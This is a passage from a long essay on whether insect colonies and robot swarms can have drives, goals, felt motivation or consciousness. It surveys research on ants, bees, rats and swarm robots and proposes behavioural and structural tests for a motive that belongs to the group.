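A defender of degrees could argue that agency, like temperature, is a useful concept even if everything has some of it. But agency does not yet have an equivalent of the thermometer, which gives much the same reading whoever uses it. Henry Potter, who has worked with Mitchell on a scientific theory of agency, told Quanta Magazine that the main task is to develop empirical indicators for measuring agency's different dimensions. Until such measures exist, a swarm's low score may reflect the choice of scale as much as anything in the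 swarm.

Before asking how much agency a system has, it may also help to ask whether it could have goals at all. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for whether a biological system is a candidate. They imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. A heart could not, because someone would have to connect it to the right blood vessels. Many insect colonies could, and beekeepers routinely move whole hives. They confine the test to biological systems, but a Jasmine swarm would fail it anyway because its robots don't reproduce.

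Agency can come in degrees even if a system must meet some condition before it has any. For a group motive, the condition is that something in the group registers what the motive is about. Nothing in the Jasmine swarm registers its total energy, so the swarm has no drive based on that total, not even a weak one. The robots' counts of waiting teammates do carry a little information about a shared shortage, so we can ask how much they carry and how strongly they affect what the group does.

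### Whether agency explains anything

Some critics doubt that even a good measure of agency would explain what organisms do. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) respond to biologists and philosophers who say that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne find no evidence that this idea could advance experimental research. In their view, goal-directedness itself needs explaining, and feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain it better than agency does.

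DiFrisco and Gawne's central complaint is circularity. If our evidence that a hare has agency is that it does things like escaping, we explain nothing by saying it escaped because of its agency. They therefore require anyone who explains behaviour by a goal to link the goal to some detectable feature of the system besides the outcome. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, has a related worry that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond differently to the same stimulus, which biologists have always recognised.

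Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that agency is a phenomenon with its own mechanisms and does not compete with them as an explanation. Melting is a real phenomenon even though it consists of molecules breaking their bonds, and physicists still find it useful to study melting in general. Similarly, Ball argues that knowing hunger evolved because it helps animals survive doesn't tell us how a body produces hunger or what a hungry animal will do. A hungry fox may ignore a hare because the chase looks hopeless or because it has young to tend. Ball hopes that a theory of agency would explain how organisms prioritize their goals.

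Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, also denies that agency is mysterious. She told Quanta Magazine that agency, as she uses the term, results from natural processes and involves neither conscious desire nor intention. She considers the claim that agency is widespread a testable hypothesis.

DiFrisco and Gawne also disagree with Ball about whether agency comes in degrees. They think agency is a psychological concept and object to extending it to organisms that cannot plausibly deliberate. Ball answers that this settles the question by definition. But he also says that it would not help to call the earliest single-celled organisms "multicellular but in groups of 1". So he accepts that some concepts do not apply below a certain point, and anyone who thinks agency comes in degrees needs a reason to think it extends as far down as bacteria or robots.

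Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They think that attributing goals, even to a part such as the heart, can be a useful shorthand and suggest hypotheses, but can also mislead. For example, biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which obscured how the workers collectively control her.

Ball is right that finding a mechanism doesn't make hunger unreal, but this defends particular drives better than it defends agency in general. In the *Camponotus* colonies, researchers could measure the empty space in the ants' crops separately from the foraging it affected, the kind of independent evidence DiFrisco and Gawne demand. When researchers removed the wall and the foragers reached hungry nestmates, the empty crop space explained why the foragers began to leave the nest sooner. A score for the colony's overall agency would not have predicted this change.

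## The view that motivation requires feeling

Some philosophers hold that to want something is to feel pleased by it, pained by its absence or drawn towards it. On this view, a system that feels none of these things has only a variable that controls its behaviour. If a Jasmine robot feels nothing, its battery reading would be no more a want than the position of the float in a toilet cistern. Similarly, the empty space in an ant colony's crops can explain when foragers leave the nest whether or not anything in the nest feels hungry, so that explanation would not establish that anything there wants food.

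DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, applies this view to needs. A plant needs water to survive and a car needs oil to run properly, but neither can care what happens to it. He concludes that plants have no goals, whereas on the self-maintenance view a plant's needs give it goals.

### The man who turns on radios

An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn helps show what might be missing. A man turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy doing it or think any good will come of it. His disposition explains why he turns the radios on, but it doesn't make the action sensible.

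Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, compares two accounts of what the man in Quinn's example lacks. On one account, he has no felt desire to turn on radios. On the other, which is Quinn's own, he doesn't believe that turning them on leads to anything good. Mogensen thinks that either such a feeling or such a belief could make the action sensible. If so, the example shows that a bare disposition is not enough, but not that feeling is necessary. A Jasmine robot has the disposition to dock, but nothing in its program amounts to a belief that charging is good.

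Mogensen also distinguishes two senses of "desire." In one, people desire whatever they intentionally act to bring about. In the other, they desire only what would evoke some positive feeling in them under the right conditions. The conditions matter because people don't feel all their desires all the time. A lawyer exhausted by work may feel nothing at the thought of moving closer to his family, yet still want to move, if the thought would please him once he had rested. So the view is more plausible if it requires a disposition to feel rather than a feeling on every occasion.

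### Motivated action without the feeling

In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri suggests that a deeper process in the brain produces both the conscious feeling of motivation and the action. He contrasts this with the intuitive theory that a bodily signal produces the feeling, which then produces the action. His evidence includes the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. It is hard to imagine that the worm has anything like the rich feeling people report, so Suri concludes that machines could also choose suitable actions and pursue them with the right intensity without feeling motivated.

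The worm shows that behaviour can change systematically with need in a very simple animal. It doesn't show that feeling plays no part in human behaviour, because feeling might produce in people the kind of change that occurs without it in worms. A defender of the feeling view can also accept this account of the worm's behaviour but deny that the worm wants food.

Research on wanting and liking gives Suri only limited support. Berridge uses "wanting" for the pull of a reward and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. They usually go together, but in addiction a person's urge to take a drug can grow while the drug gives no more pleasure than before, or even less. Pleasure therefore can't be what makes every pursuit a motivated one. But a craving is often intensely felt, so this evidence doesn't separate wanting from feeling in general. A stronger counterexample would be someone who pursues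 something without feeling drawn to it at all, though defenders of the view would probably say about that person what they say about the man with the radios.

The two views require different evidence that a collective has motivation. If Suri is right, we need to know whether some state of the group changes what the group does, and how strongly. The evidence on the crops of the *Camponotus* ants largely meets this requirement. If motivation has to be felt, we also need evidence that the colony itself has an experience.

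### Experience in a bee and in a swarm

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Barron and Klein argue that insects have subjective experience. They start from vertebrates, in which structures in the midbrain combine information from the senses into a simulation of the moving animal in space. This helps the animal navigate and allow for the effects of its own movement. When a bee turns left, for example, the whole scene slides to the right across her eyes, and she has to distinguish this from real movement in the scene. Barron and Klein claim that an integrated representation of the world from the animal's own perspective is enough for experience. Since structures in the insect brain do a similar job, they conclude that insects have experience too.

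The argument depends on a theory by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. As *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains, Merker holds that the midbrain can support consciousness without a cortex, and Barron and Klein treat the central complex, a region of the insect brain, as the counterpart of one part of the midbrain. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* rejects Merker's theory, citing strong evidence that people need a cerebral cortex to have experiences. One can also accept that a bee's brain models her body in space and still doubt that the model is felt. Many robots build maps and track their own positions on them, and few people think this is enough for experience.

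Researchers take insect experience more seriously than they once did. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review evidence on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep, but say there can still be no formal certainty. *Phenomenal interface theory* notes that the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness recognises a realistic possibility of consciousness in insects. It adds that a list of behavioural signs would not explain how or why insects are conscious.

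Even if insects have experience, it might not include wanting. Barron and Klein's argument concerns an animal's perspective on the world, and a creature could have a perspective without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. DeGrazia discusses the possibility that insects are conscious in this way but not sentient, meaning that they lack the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

Suppose, however, that every bee in a swarm of 5,000 has experiences and feels drawn to a good nest site. There would then be 5,000 perspectives, each centred on one bee. To extend Barron and Klein's argument to the swarm, we would have to show that something combines information from the bees into a model centred on the swarm. Nobody has shown that the scouts' dances and stop signals form such a model. Its absence wouldn't prove that the swarm experiences nothing, because Barron and Klein claim only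 that such a model is sufficient for experience.

Søvik and Perry (2016) set a stricter condition, arguing that sentience requires a centralised nervous system that can integrate sensory information and motor output. Individual bees and ants have one, but no swarm or colony does. Søvik and Perry were tracing how sentience evolved in animals, however, and it is less clear that their condition should apply to every possible system.

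Friedman and Søvik (2019), in *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, use colonies to test theories of consciousness, rather than using a theory to decide whether colonies are conscious. They find that colonies meet many of the prerequisites for awareness that people and individual honeybees meet. This could mean that colonies are aware, or that the prerequisites are too easy to meet.

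The British magazine Prospect reports their suggestion that researchers could test a colony's emotional state by training it with rewards and punishments, much as people train dogs. It also describes an idea about the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which people see edges that nobody has drawn. If ants walked in single file along one of the missing edges, the swarm might be seeing the illusion even though no single ant was. But the line would show only how the ants respond to the gap, not that anything sees an edge there. A trained colony's responses could also come from the memories of individual ants.

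### Could a group be conscious?

Most people find the idea of a conscious group absurd. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that materialists have trouble explaining why it is absurd. Materialists think people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved like us would be conscious even if their bodies were very different.

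Schwitzgebel then imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths, hold conversations and appreciate Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect understands Shakespeare. A materialist would find it hard to call these aliens unconscious just because their parts can move around. And if a clever group of insects can be conscious, a group no cleverer than a rabbit could be too.

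The United States, he argues, has the features that materialists usually think matter. It responds flexibly to threats, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and moves a great deal of information between its parts. He estimates the connections in a human brain as follows:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴

For the country, he counts the light-sensitive cells in people's eyes and supposes that 1/300 of what stimulates them amounts to information from other people:

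3 × 10⁸ people × 10⁸ cells × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

The match depends heavily on the choice of 1/300, and Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. Still, the figures show that most swarms fall far short of his example. Greenwald and colleagues recorded 1,227 food exchanges while three ant colonies filled up, about the number of connections a single human neuron has. Ants also communicate by touch and scent, so the total amount of communication is larger, but the case for a conscious country does not apply to a colony of 70 ants or a swarm of 50 robots.

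Some replies to Schwitzgebel would exclude groups of any size. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain, because he wanted to rule out swarms of bees that feel pain as one. Schwitzgebel answers with an example from Ned Block. If tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons and you went on acting and talking as before, Putnam's rule would imply that you had lost consciousness. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, also rejects the rule and argues that conscious ants would not prevent a colony from being conscious. Oddly, the rule would make evidence that individual bees feel pain count against the swarm feeling pain, but it would not exclude a swarm of unfeeling robots.

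The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory has a similar effect. It holds that when one system is inside another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. A single ant's brain probably integrates more than the contacts between ants do, so the ant would be conscious and the colony would not. Schwitzgebel objects that in a large enough election, one extra ballot could make the electorate integrate more information than any voter does, and so make every voter unconscious.

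Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers a more selective rule. Roughly, a group is not conscious if its members' conscious thoughts about the group are the only reason it acts as though it were conscious. Soldiers and voters think about their country, so the rule seems to exclude the United States, but it allows that the mammoths could be conscious.

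Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies with the case of Leo, who processes video for a conscious group. One day Leo is depressed and works only because he thinks the group depends on him. On one reading of Kammerer's rule, the group stops seeing what is on the video that day and starts again when Leo cheers up, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Kammerer's rule wouldn't exclude an ant colony in any case, since nobody supposes that an ant has to think about her colony to forage.

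David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from those of individual people. This objection is weaker for ant colonies, since a colony's food intake and choice of nest both depend largely on how its members interact. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given a reason to believe in group consciousness, a challenge to materialists to find a better theory, or a reason to distrust theories that try to cover every possible mind. His argument removes some reasons for thinking that a group could never feel, but it is not evidence that any existing swarm does.

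### Would an unfelt want matter morally?

DeGrazia thinks that if a robot or a colony could be motivated without feeling anything, it would not matter whether people thwarted it. In his view, something has moral status only if it has interests and people have obligations to it based on those interests. He argues that all and only sentient beings have interests. He counts satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring as sentience, so a robot with no sense of touch could qualify if it minded failing at its job. But a robot that consciously thought and had aims, yet cared about nothing, would have no moral status, because nobody could do anything for its sake.

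The philosopher Frances Kamm asked DeGrazia to imagine angels who feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant but prefer to act morally. Stopping them from doing so seems to go against their interests. DeGrazia replies that if the angels care about being stopped, they will tend to feel frustrated, which makes them sentient. If they really feel nothing, they are invulnerable and have no interests. He holds this view tentatively, and offers unpersuaded readers an amendment under which a being has interests only if it is conscious and has either sentience or values. Even under the amendment, an unconscious system with a drive has no interests.

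Mogensen agrees that a being without emotions, moods, pleasures or pains can't be benefited or harmed, but he argues that people could still wrong it. He imagines Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot and never feels joy or sorrow. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, and acts on them. Mogensen compares interfering with her to secretly adding meat to a vegan housemate's stew, which is wrong even if the housemate would be healthier for it. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy berry. So in his view autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by rational reflection, can give a being moral status even if it has no capacity for feeling.

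The difference would affect what people owed her, because Mogensen thinks that a being's welfare has a special role in creating duties to help it, while autonomy calls for respect and non-interference. He is more cautious about whether Artemis would have to be conscious, since justified beliefs about the world may require conscious perception, in which case an unconscious machine could not be autonomous in his sense. He therefore concludes that moral status may not require feeling, and leaves open whether it requires some other kind of experience.

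In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) argues that if getting what one desires is good in itself for whoever desires it, some beings with no capacity for consciousness probably have a welfare. A defender of robot interests might apply this argument by counting a drive as a desire, but a drive wouldn't qualify in the sense of "desire" that Mogensen favours in the 2025 paper, which involves feeling.

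### What the robots and ants would need

A Jasmine robot would have interests on DeGrazia's account only if a low battery felt bad to it, and moral status on Mogensen's only if it could consider whether recharging was worth doing and act on its answer. Comparing two stored priorities meets neither condition. The swarm is even further from meeting them, since it doesn't register its total energy.

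The "minimise surprise" robots make predictions, but a prediction error need not be unpleasant. In the offline version, even an unpleasant error wouldn't change what the robots do until an engineer evolved new controllers. The robots also don't judge whether steady sensor readings are worth having.

Individual ants are the most likely to feel hunger, and if they do, DeGrazia's account gives each of them interests. Someone who starved a nest of 69 ants might then wrong 69 individuals. Counting the colony as a seventieth would require evidence that the colony itself had an unpleasant experience, and the slower emptying of a forager's crop is not evidence of that. Mogensen's account doesn't support counting the colony either, because keeping a stable preference between two nests is not the same as judging that one of them is worth choosing. But if Suri is right that motivation doesn't require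 feeling, the colony could be motivated to eat without being wronged when it is left hungry.

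## Behavioural tests for goal-directed control

Experiments can show what a system's behaviour depends on, whether or not motivation has to be felt. Four tests help to distinguish a motivated system from one with fixed responses. From easiest to hardest to pass, they test whether the system responds differently to the same stimulus when its internal state changes, reaches the same end by another route when blocked, trades one need off against another, and stops an action once its outcome has lost its value. Only the last directly tests for goal-directed control, in which an action depends on its expected outcome and that outcome's current value.

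### Changed states, blocked routes and competing needs

State dependence is easy to demonstrate. The Jasmine robots and the *Camponotus* foragers show it, but a vending machine does too. The test therefore excludes only systems whose response never varies.

Blocking the usual route is a harder test. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes robots that cross a field of small obstacles together and then meet a wall. They collectively choose the largest opening, move their formation in front of it and go through.

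Robots can also get past an obstacle by luck. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (2025), each robot heads for its own target but makes random turns, which let robots that are blocking each other slip past. Someone who saw only the successful detour might think the robots had found a new route. A deep dead end would be a better test, because the robot has to move away from its target to get out. A robot that always heads roughly towards the target would keep returning to the end wall until a long run of random turns freed it. But a robot with the rule "keep the wall on your left" could get out quickly, so even a good detour doesn't show that a robot is guided by where it will end up.

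A trade-off test gives the system two needs that it can't fully meet at once. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders at a harmful 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones held very sweet sugar water, but used the hot ones more as the unheated ones became less sweet. They chose by colours they had learned to associate with the feeders, so the trade-off involved the brain, not just the sense organs.

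Bumblebees also weigh effort against sweetness. Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, gave them artificial flowers with slippery surfaces, some harder to handle than others. If one flower gives a bee 10 units of energy for 1 spent, another gives her 15 for 3 spent, and each takes ten seconds, the first gives more energy per unit spent (10 against 5) but the second gives more per second (1.5 against 1). The bees' choices were consistent with maximising energy per second.

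However, a system can make a trade-off without expecting any outcome. A robot that adds 5 points for sweetness, subtracts 4 for heat and goes to the option with the higher total would pass a trade-off test. A bee could do much the same if she were attracted to one colour and repelled by another, without anticipating sugar or heat.

### Working for spoiled food

Psychologists developed outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for and others to the free food. To create such an aversion, experimenters typically let a rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill.

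Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, since both groups had acquired a food aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

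The result is much more informative because the lever delivered no food during the test. If it had, the rat might have pressed less simply because pressing was punished with something disgusting. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately to press less: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. For a goal-directed rat:

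tendency to press = expectation that pressing brings the food × current value of the food

If the rat's expectation that pressing the lever will bring food is 0.9 and the food is worth 10, its tendency to press is their product, 9. An aversion that reduces the food's value to 0 also reduces the tendency to 0, before the rat touches the lever again. In a rat that presses from habit, the sight of the lever triggers pressing directly. Its tendency might also be 9, but the aversion doesn't change it, because nothing has happened at the lever to weaken the link between seeing it and pressing.

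Brain damage can affect how an animal uses its memory of a food's value without removing its reaction to the food itself. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to a region involved in taste still learned to press levers and pull chains for food. The damage weakened the effect of devaluation, but only in tests without food.

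Experimenters can also devalue a food without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had worked for one flavour of a liquid food were given 45 minutes to fill up on either that flavour or another. After limited training, they pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour they had worked for. The same mice took both tests and drank similar amounts each time, so fullness alone can't explain the difference.

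### From goal to habit

With more training, the same action can stop depending on its outcome. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that about 360 pairings of pressing and food can produce a habit when a rat is free to press throughout a long session. But rats that earned food only during 30-second tones were still goal-directed after about 1,054 pairings. Predictability seems to matter, because rats developed a habit when every tone brought food but not when only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

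*Stimulus control of habits* shows how much the conclusion depends on testing without food. Rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two stimuli, and some then acquired an aversion to the sugar pellets they had earned. When pressing delivered no pellets, the rats with the aversion pressed as much as those without it. They pressed less once pressing delivered pellets again, so a test run only with pellets would have made a habit look like goal-directed behaviour.

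Researchers disagree about whether making a rat ill is enough to devalue a food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and became ill once afterwards. Only rats that could then taste the sugar water again pressed less in the test. On this account, illness leaves a rat ready to find the food disgusting, but the rat discovers this only by tasting it again. Robert Rescorla, however, found a devaluation effect without a second tasting.

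Balleine and colleagues think the disagreement depends partly on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after a session with sugar water. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to spoil the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the first eight performed the final action less than the others, but the opening action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the opening action and had no further effect on the final one. Cues associated with the reward may directly affect the last step, while earlier steps depend on what the animal has learned about the reward's value.

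An animal may also need relevant experience before thirst changes its behaviour. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats to press for a sweet drink when they were not thirsty, then tested some of them after 22.5 hours without water. The thirsty rats pressed more than the others only if they had tasted the drink while thirsty before the test. If drive were a general energiser, as Hull proposed, thirst would increase pressing with or without that experience.

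### Devaluation in individual insects

Some insects pass a version of the test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which crickets went without water for three days and then received water four times, each time just after an odour. A day later, researchers let them drink until they stopped. The crickets then showed no significant preference for the odour, though controls confirmed that they could still smell, move and explore. Crickets that had received four pairings a day for three days still preferred the odour after drinking their fill. Giving all twelve pairings in one day did not have the same effect, so the spacing of the pairings matters as well as their number.

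Honeybees also respond less to an odour associated with sugar after researchers pair the sugar with bitter quinine. But in the bee and cricket experiments, the reward followed the odour whatever the insect did. The insects were learning what an odour predicts, whereas the rats learned what their own action would bring. The results show that an insect's response can depend on a reward's current value, but not that the insect acts in order to get the reward.

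The mechanism may also be simple. In Mizunami's model, a cricket approaches the odour only if the learned odour signal coincides with activity in certain other neurons, which are inactive when the cricket has had enough water. Long training makes the odour signal strong enough to trigger the approach alone. An engineer could program the same behaviour by requiring two conditions at first and removing one after enough training.

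### The closest experiments on groups

There seems to be no published devaluation test on a whole insect colony or a robot swarm. Swarms can reverse a decision, though. In *CIMAX* (2019), robots used the pattern of light around them to agree on a direction, and in all five runs they changed direction when the experimenters inverted the pattern. But they could sense the new light, so they didn't need to remember or expect anything.

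Leaf-cutting ants come closer to showing goal-directed control. They use leaves to grow a fungus that is the colony's main food, so a leaf's value depends on its effect on the fungus. Arenas and Roces (2017), in *Avoidance of plants unsuitable for the symbiotic fungus in leaf-cutting ants*, gave groups of about 1,000 workers privet leaves containing a fungicide that the ants could not detect. The next day, the ants could choose between untreated privet and rose, and privet's share of the leaves they took had fallen from 0.43 to 0.07.

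The researchers then removed the ants from the waste chambers and swapped the chambers with those of other groups, which had eaten only untreated leaves and had never handled the harmful ones. In these groups, privet's share fell from 0.42 to 0.16. A week after the researchers emptied the chambers, the share was still only 0.22.

During each choice test, the researchers intercepted ants carrying leaves, so the ants could not learn anything new about the leaves from the fungus. In this respect the test resembles one in which a rat presses a lever that delivers nothing. But the leaves were in front of the ants, so an ant that refuses privet is more like a rat that refuses a pellet than one that stops pressing the lever. To match the rat experiment, researchers would have to remove the privet and find that fewer ants took the path that used to lead to it.

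The ants' individual memories could also explain the result. About a third of foragers visited the waste chamber. When Arenas and Roces confined foragers for three hours with waste from fungicide-treated blackberry leaves, blackberry's share of their choices fell from 0.51 to 0.22. *Long-term avoidance memory formation is associated with a transient increase* links this kind of avoidance to temporary changes in individual ants' brains. Nestmates that had not been in the waste chamber also took slightly less blackberry, perhaps because they learned from the others while foraging. The effect may not be general. *Communication or Toxicity* cites one species that began rejecting treated bait after about 48 hours, and a study of another species in which researchers did not observe this communication.

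Honeybees can affect each other's response to a food source more directly. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes how a forager that has met a predator at a food source stops other bees from dancing to advertise that source. This reduces recruitment there even if the dancers have not met the predator. However, a dancer that has been stopped may still expect to find the same things at the source.

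### A thought experiment with two foods

In a hypothetical experiment, an ant nest has two corridors, one leading to almond-flavoured sugar water and the other to orange-flavoured sugar water. The foods are equally nourishing, and foragers have learned to use both corridors equally. Experimenters close the corridors, move half the foragers to a separate chamber, let them eat the almond food, and make them ill. They later give these ants more of it so that the ants learn how they now react to it, then wait until none remains in their crops. They then return the ants to the nest, where no ant can sample the almond food again.

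After several hours, the experimenter reopens the corridors with both feeders empty and out of sight. She records which corridor each forager enters and removes that ant before the next one leaves, so that the ants can't follow each other. She then does the same with the orange food in a second set of colonies, in case ants prefer one flavour or side.

Suppose 100 foragers leave, and 50 of them have been ill. In a threshold-driven swarm, an empty crop sends a forager out, and scent on the floor guides her. The illness changed neither the thresholds nor the scent, so about 50 ants would enter each corridor. If the feeders were full, these ants might reject the almond food when they tasted it, but they would be responding to the food itself.

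If each ant learns only from her own experience, the 50 that have been ill would choose orange and the others would split evenly. About 25 ants would therefore enter the almond corridor. With q as the share of foragers that have been ill:

share entering the almond corridor = ½ × (1 − q)

A collective with a shared value estimate would have some state that recorded what the almond food was currently worth to the group and affected every forager's choice. Its healthy foragers would therefore avoid the almond corridor too, and if the effect were strong, perhaps only 5 of the 100 ants would enter it. Individual learning, by contrast, predicts that 25 of the 50 healthy foragers will choose almond. But healthy foragers would also avoid almond if the sick ants had passed on their aversion one nestmate at a time. Distinguishing this from a shared estimate requires looking at how the information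 is stored and used.

The same design would work for robots that collect two kinds of fuel cell, if one kind began to drain the group's store. The Jasmine swarm would fail a simpler version. If a dock started draining batteries instead of charging them, a robot low on charge would still approach the dock's signal, because its program keeps no record of what docking did last time. The offline "minimise surprise" robots would also fail, since their networks don't change while they work. The online version could abandon a behaviour that had started to score badly, but only after running it again and receiving the bad scores, which the test has to prevent.

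### Scripts and other misleading results

A designer who knows the test in advance can make a robot pass it. The rule "After the almond food causes damage, use the orange corridor" would be enough, even if the robot had no record of where either corridor led. Experimenters can check for this by changing the details without warning, for instance by swapping the foods between corridors before devaluing one, by feeding the colony almond food until it is sated instead of making ants ill, or by restoring the food's value later.

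A script that has to cover every case quickly becomes long. Suppose ten corridors lead to ten foods, each of which can be good or bad. A robot that stores where each corridor leads and what each food is worth needs 20 entries, whereas a script with a separate instruction for every combination of good and bad foods needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a robot copes with combinations its designer never considered, stored outcomes and values become a much better explanation than a script. If the designer built in those 20 entries, the robot would still have goal-directed control in the sense the test measures.

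Failure on the test can also have several explanations. A rat that has formed a habit keeps pressing for food it would refuse, although its pressing was goal-directed earlier in training and may become so again. Bouton reports that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control. A colony that had used the same two corridors for weeks might fail for a similar reason, so it would be worth testing colonies after different amounts of training.

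A colony could also fail the test because the information had not yet spread. Leaf-cutting ants keep collecting harmful leaves for several hours before they reject them, and a test during that time would show no effect. Cleaning the corridors could cause a failure too, if the scent on the floor was the colony's only record of where each one led.

A colony could fail in any of these ways and still have a drive. A hungry rat that presses a lever out of habit is still hungry, and a colony could send out more foragers when its members' crops were empty without learning which corridor was no longer worth using.

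## Structural tests for a state that belongs to the group

Even if a whole colony avoided the almond corridor, researchers would still need to find out whether the aversion belonged to the colony or only to its ants. Any supposed group motive raises the same problem. "The swarm is hungry" could refer to something in the swarm that guides its behaviour, or it could just summarise the members, like the average age of the passengers on a bus, which has no effect on where the bus goes.

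### Four questions about a group state

Four questions help to tell a state of the group from a summary of its members:

1. Is there a variable that carries information about the group as a whole?
2. Do the members respond to it?
3. Does changing it, and nothing else, change what the group does?
4. Does the group use it to compare possible outcomes?

A group has a drive if some variable tracks a shortage affecting the whole group, the members respond to that variable, and changing the variable alone changes how hard the group works to correct the shortage. Goal-directed control also requires the ability to compare outcomes. Ismael's self-representational loop is more demanding still, because the variable would have to be part of a model of the group in its surroundings.

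Ants on a forked path respond to its scent, which carries information no single ant has about how many ants have recently used each branch. An experimenter could change only the scent by wiping one branch clean and leaving the food in place, and the traffic should then move to the other branch. But the colony doesn't seem to use the scent to compare outcomes, since some species stay on a long branch after a short one opens. The scent is therefore a good candidate for a group state, but not for hunger, because it depends on where the ants have been going rather than on how much food the colony needs.

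A shared store of food, like the one some foraging robots kept in their nest, comes closer to a state that belongs to the group because the robots respond to a shortage that affects all of them. An experimenter could secretly remove half the food and see whether more robots left the nest. If a computer in the nest broadcast the food level, she could also broadcast a false level without touching the food. If more robots then left, they would be responding to the broadcast number, and the food would affect them only by changing that number. The robots would not be comparing outcomes in either test, because each robot leaves when the level crosses a threshold, without estimating what the trip will bring.

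Summed battery charge is harder to test, because nobody can change the sum without changing at least one battery. But one can redistribute the charge while keeping the sum the same. On the Jasmine team's energy scale, ten inertial robots with 150 units each have 1,500 in total, and so do five with 180 and five with 120. All ten robots in the first group are hungry, while in the second, five are working and five are dead. Since the groups behave differently with the same sum, the sum isn't what controls their behaviour.

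The sugar-fed ants should give the opposite result. Since recipients take food in proportion to the room left in their crops, a forager should unload as much to four nestmates that are all 40% full as to four that are 0%, 20%, 60% and 80% full. How much she unloads depends on the total room in the crops of the ants she meets, whereas the swarm's total charge does not affect a Jasmine robot.

### A hierarchy of information processing

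These questions require a candidate variable. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a more general test in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They think any agent must pass it, whatever the agent is made of. They sort systems into three classes by how the output R depends on the input I, with ε as random error.

A Class I system only scales its input:

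R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)

The multiplier α can drift over time but never depends on the input. Someone who knows α can therefore recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. Kagan and colleagues put simple reflexes and ordinary resistors in this class.

A Class II system applies a fixed rule, T, that can change the input irreversibly and can draw on a memory of earlier inputs:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

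Their possible example from biology is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

In a Class III system, the rule itself changes after each output:

R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + ε(t)

T(t + 1) = G(T(t), R(t))

G specifies how the latest output alters the rule for the next input. Models of biological neural networks belong to Class III, and Kagan and colleagues argue that only systems in this class can be agents.

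They simulated one device of each class. The Class I device was a switch that alternated between two levels of amplification. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The Class III device was a memristor that also slowly adjusted its own sensitivity and baseline to keep its internal activity near set targets.

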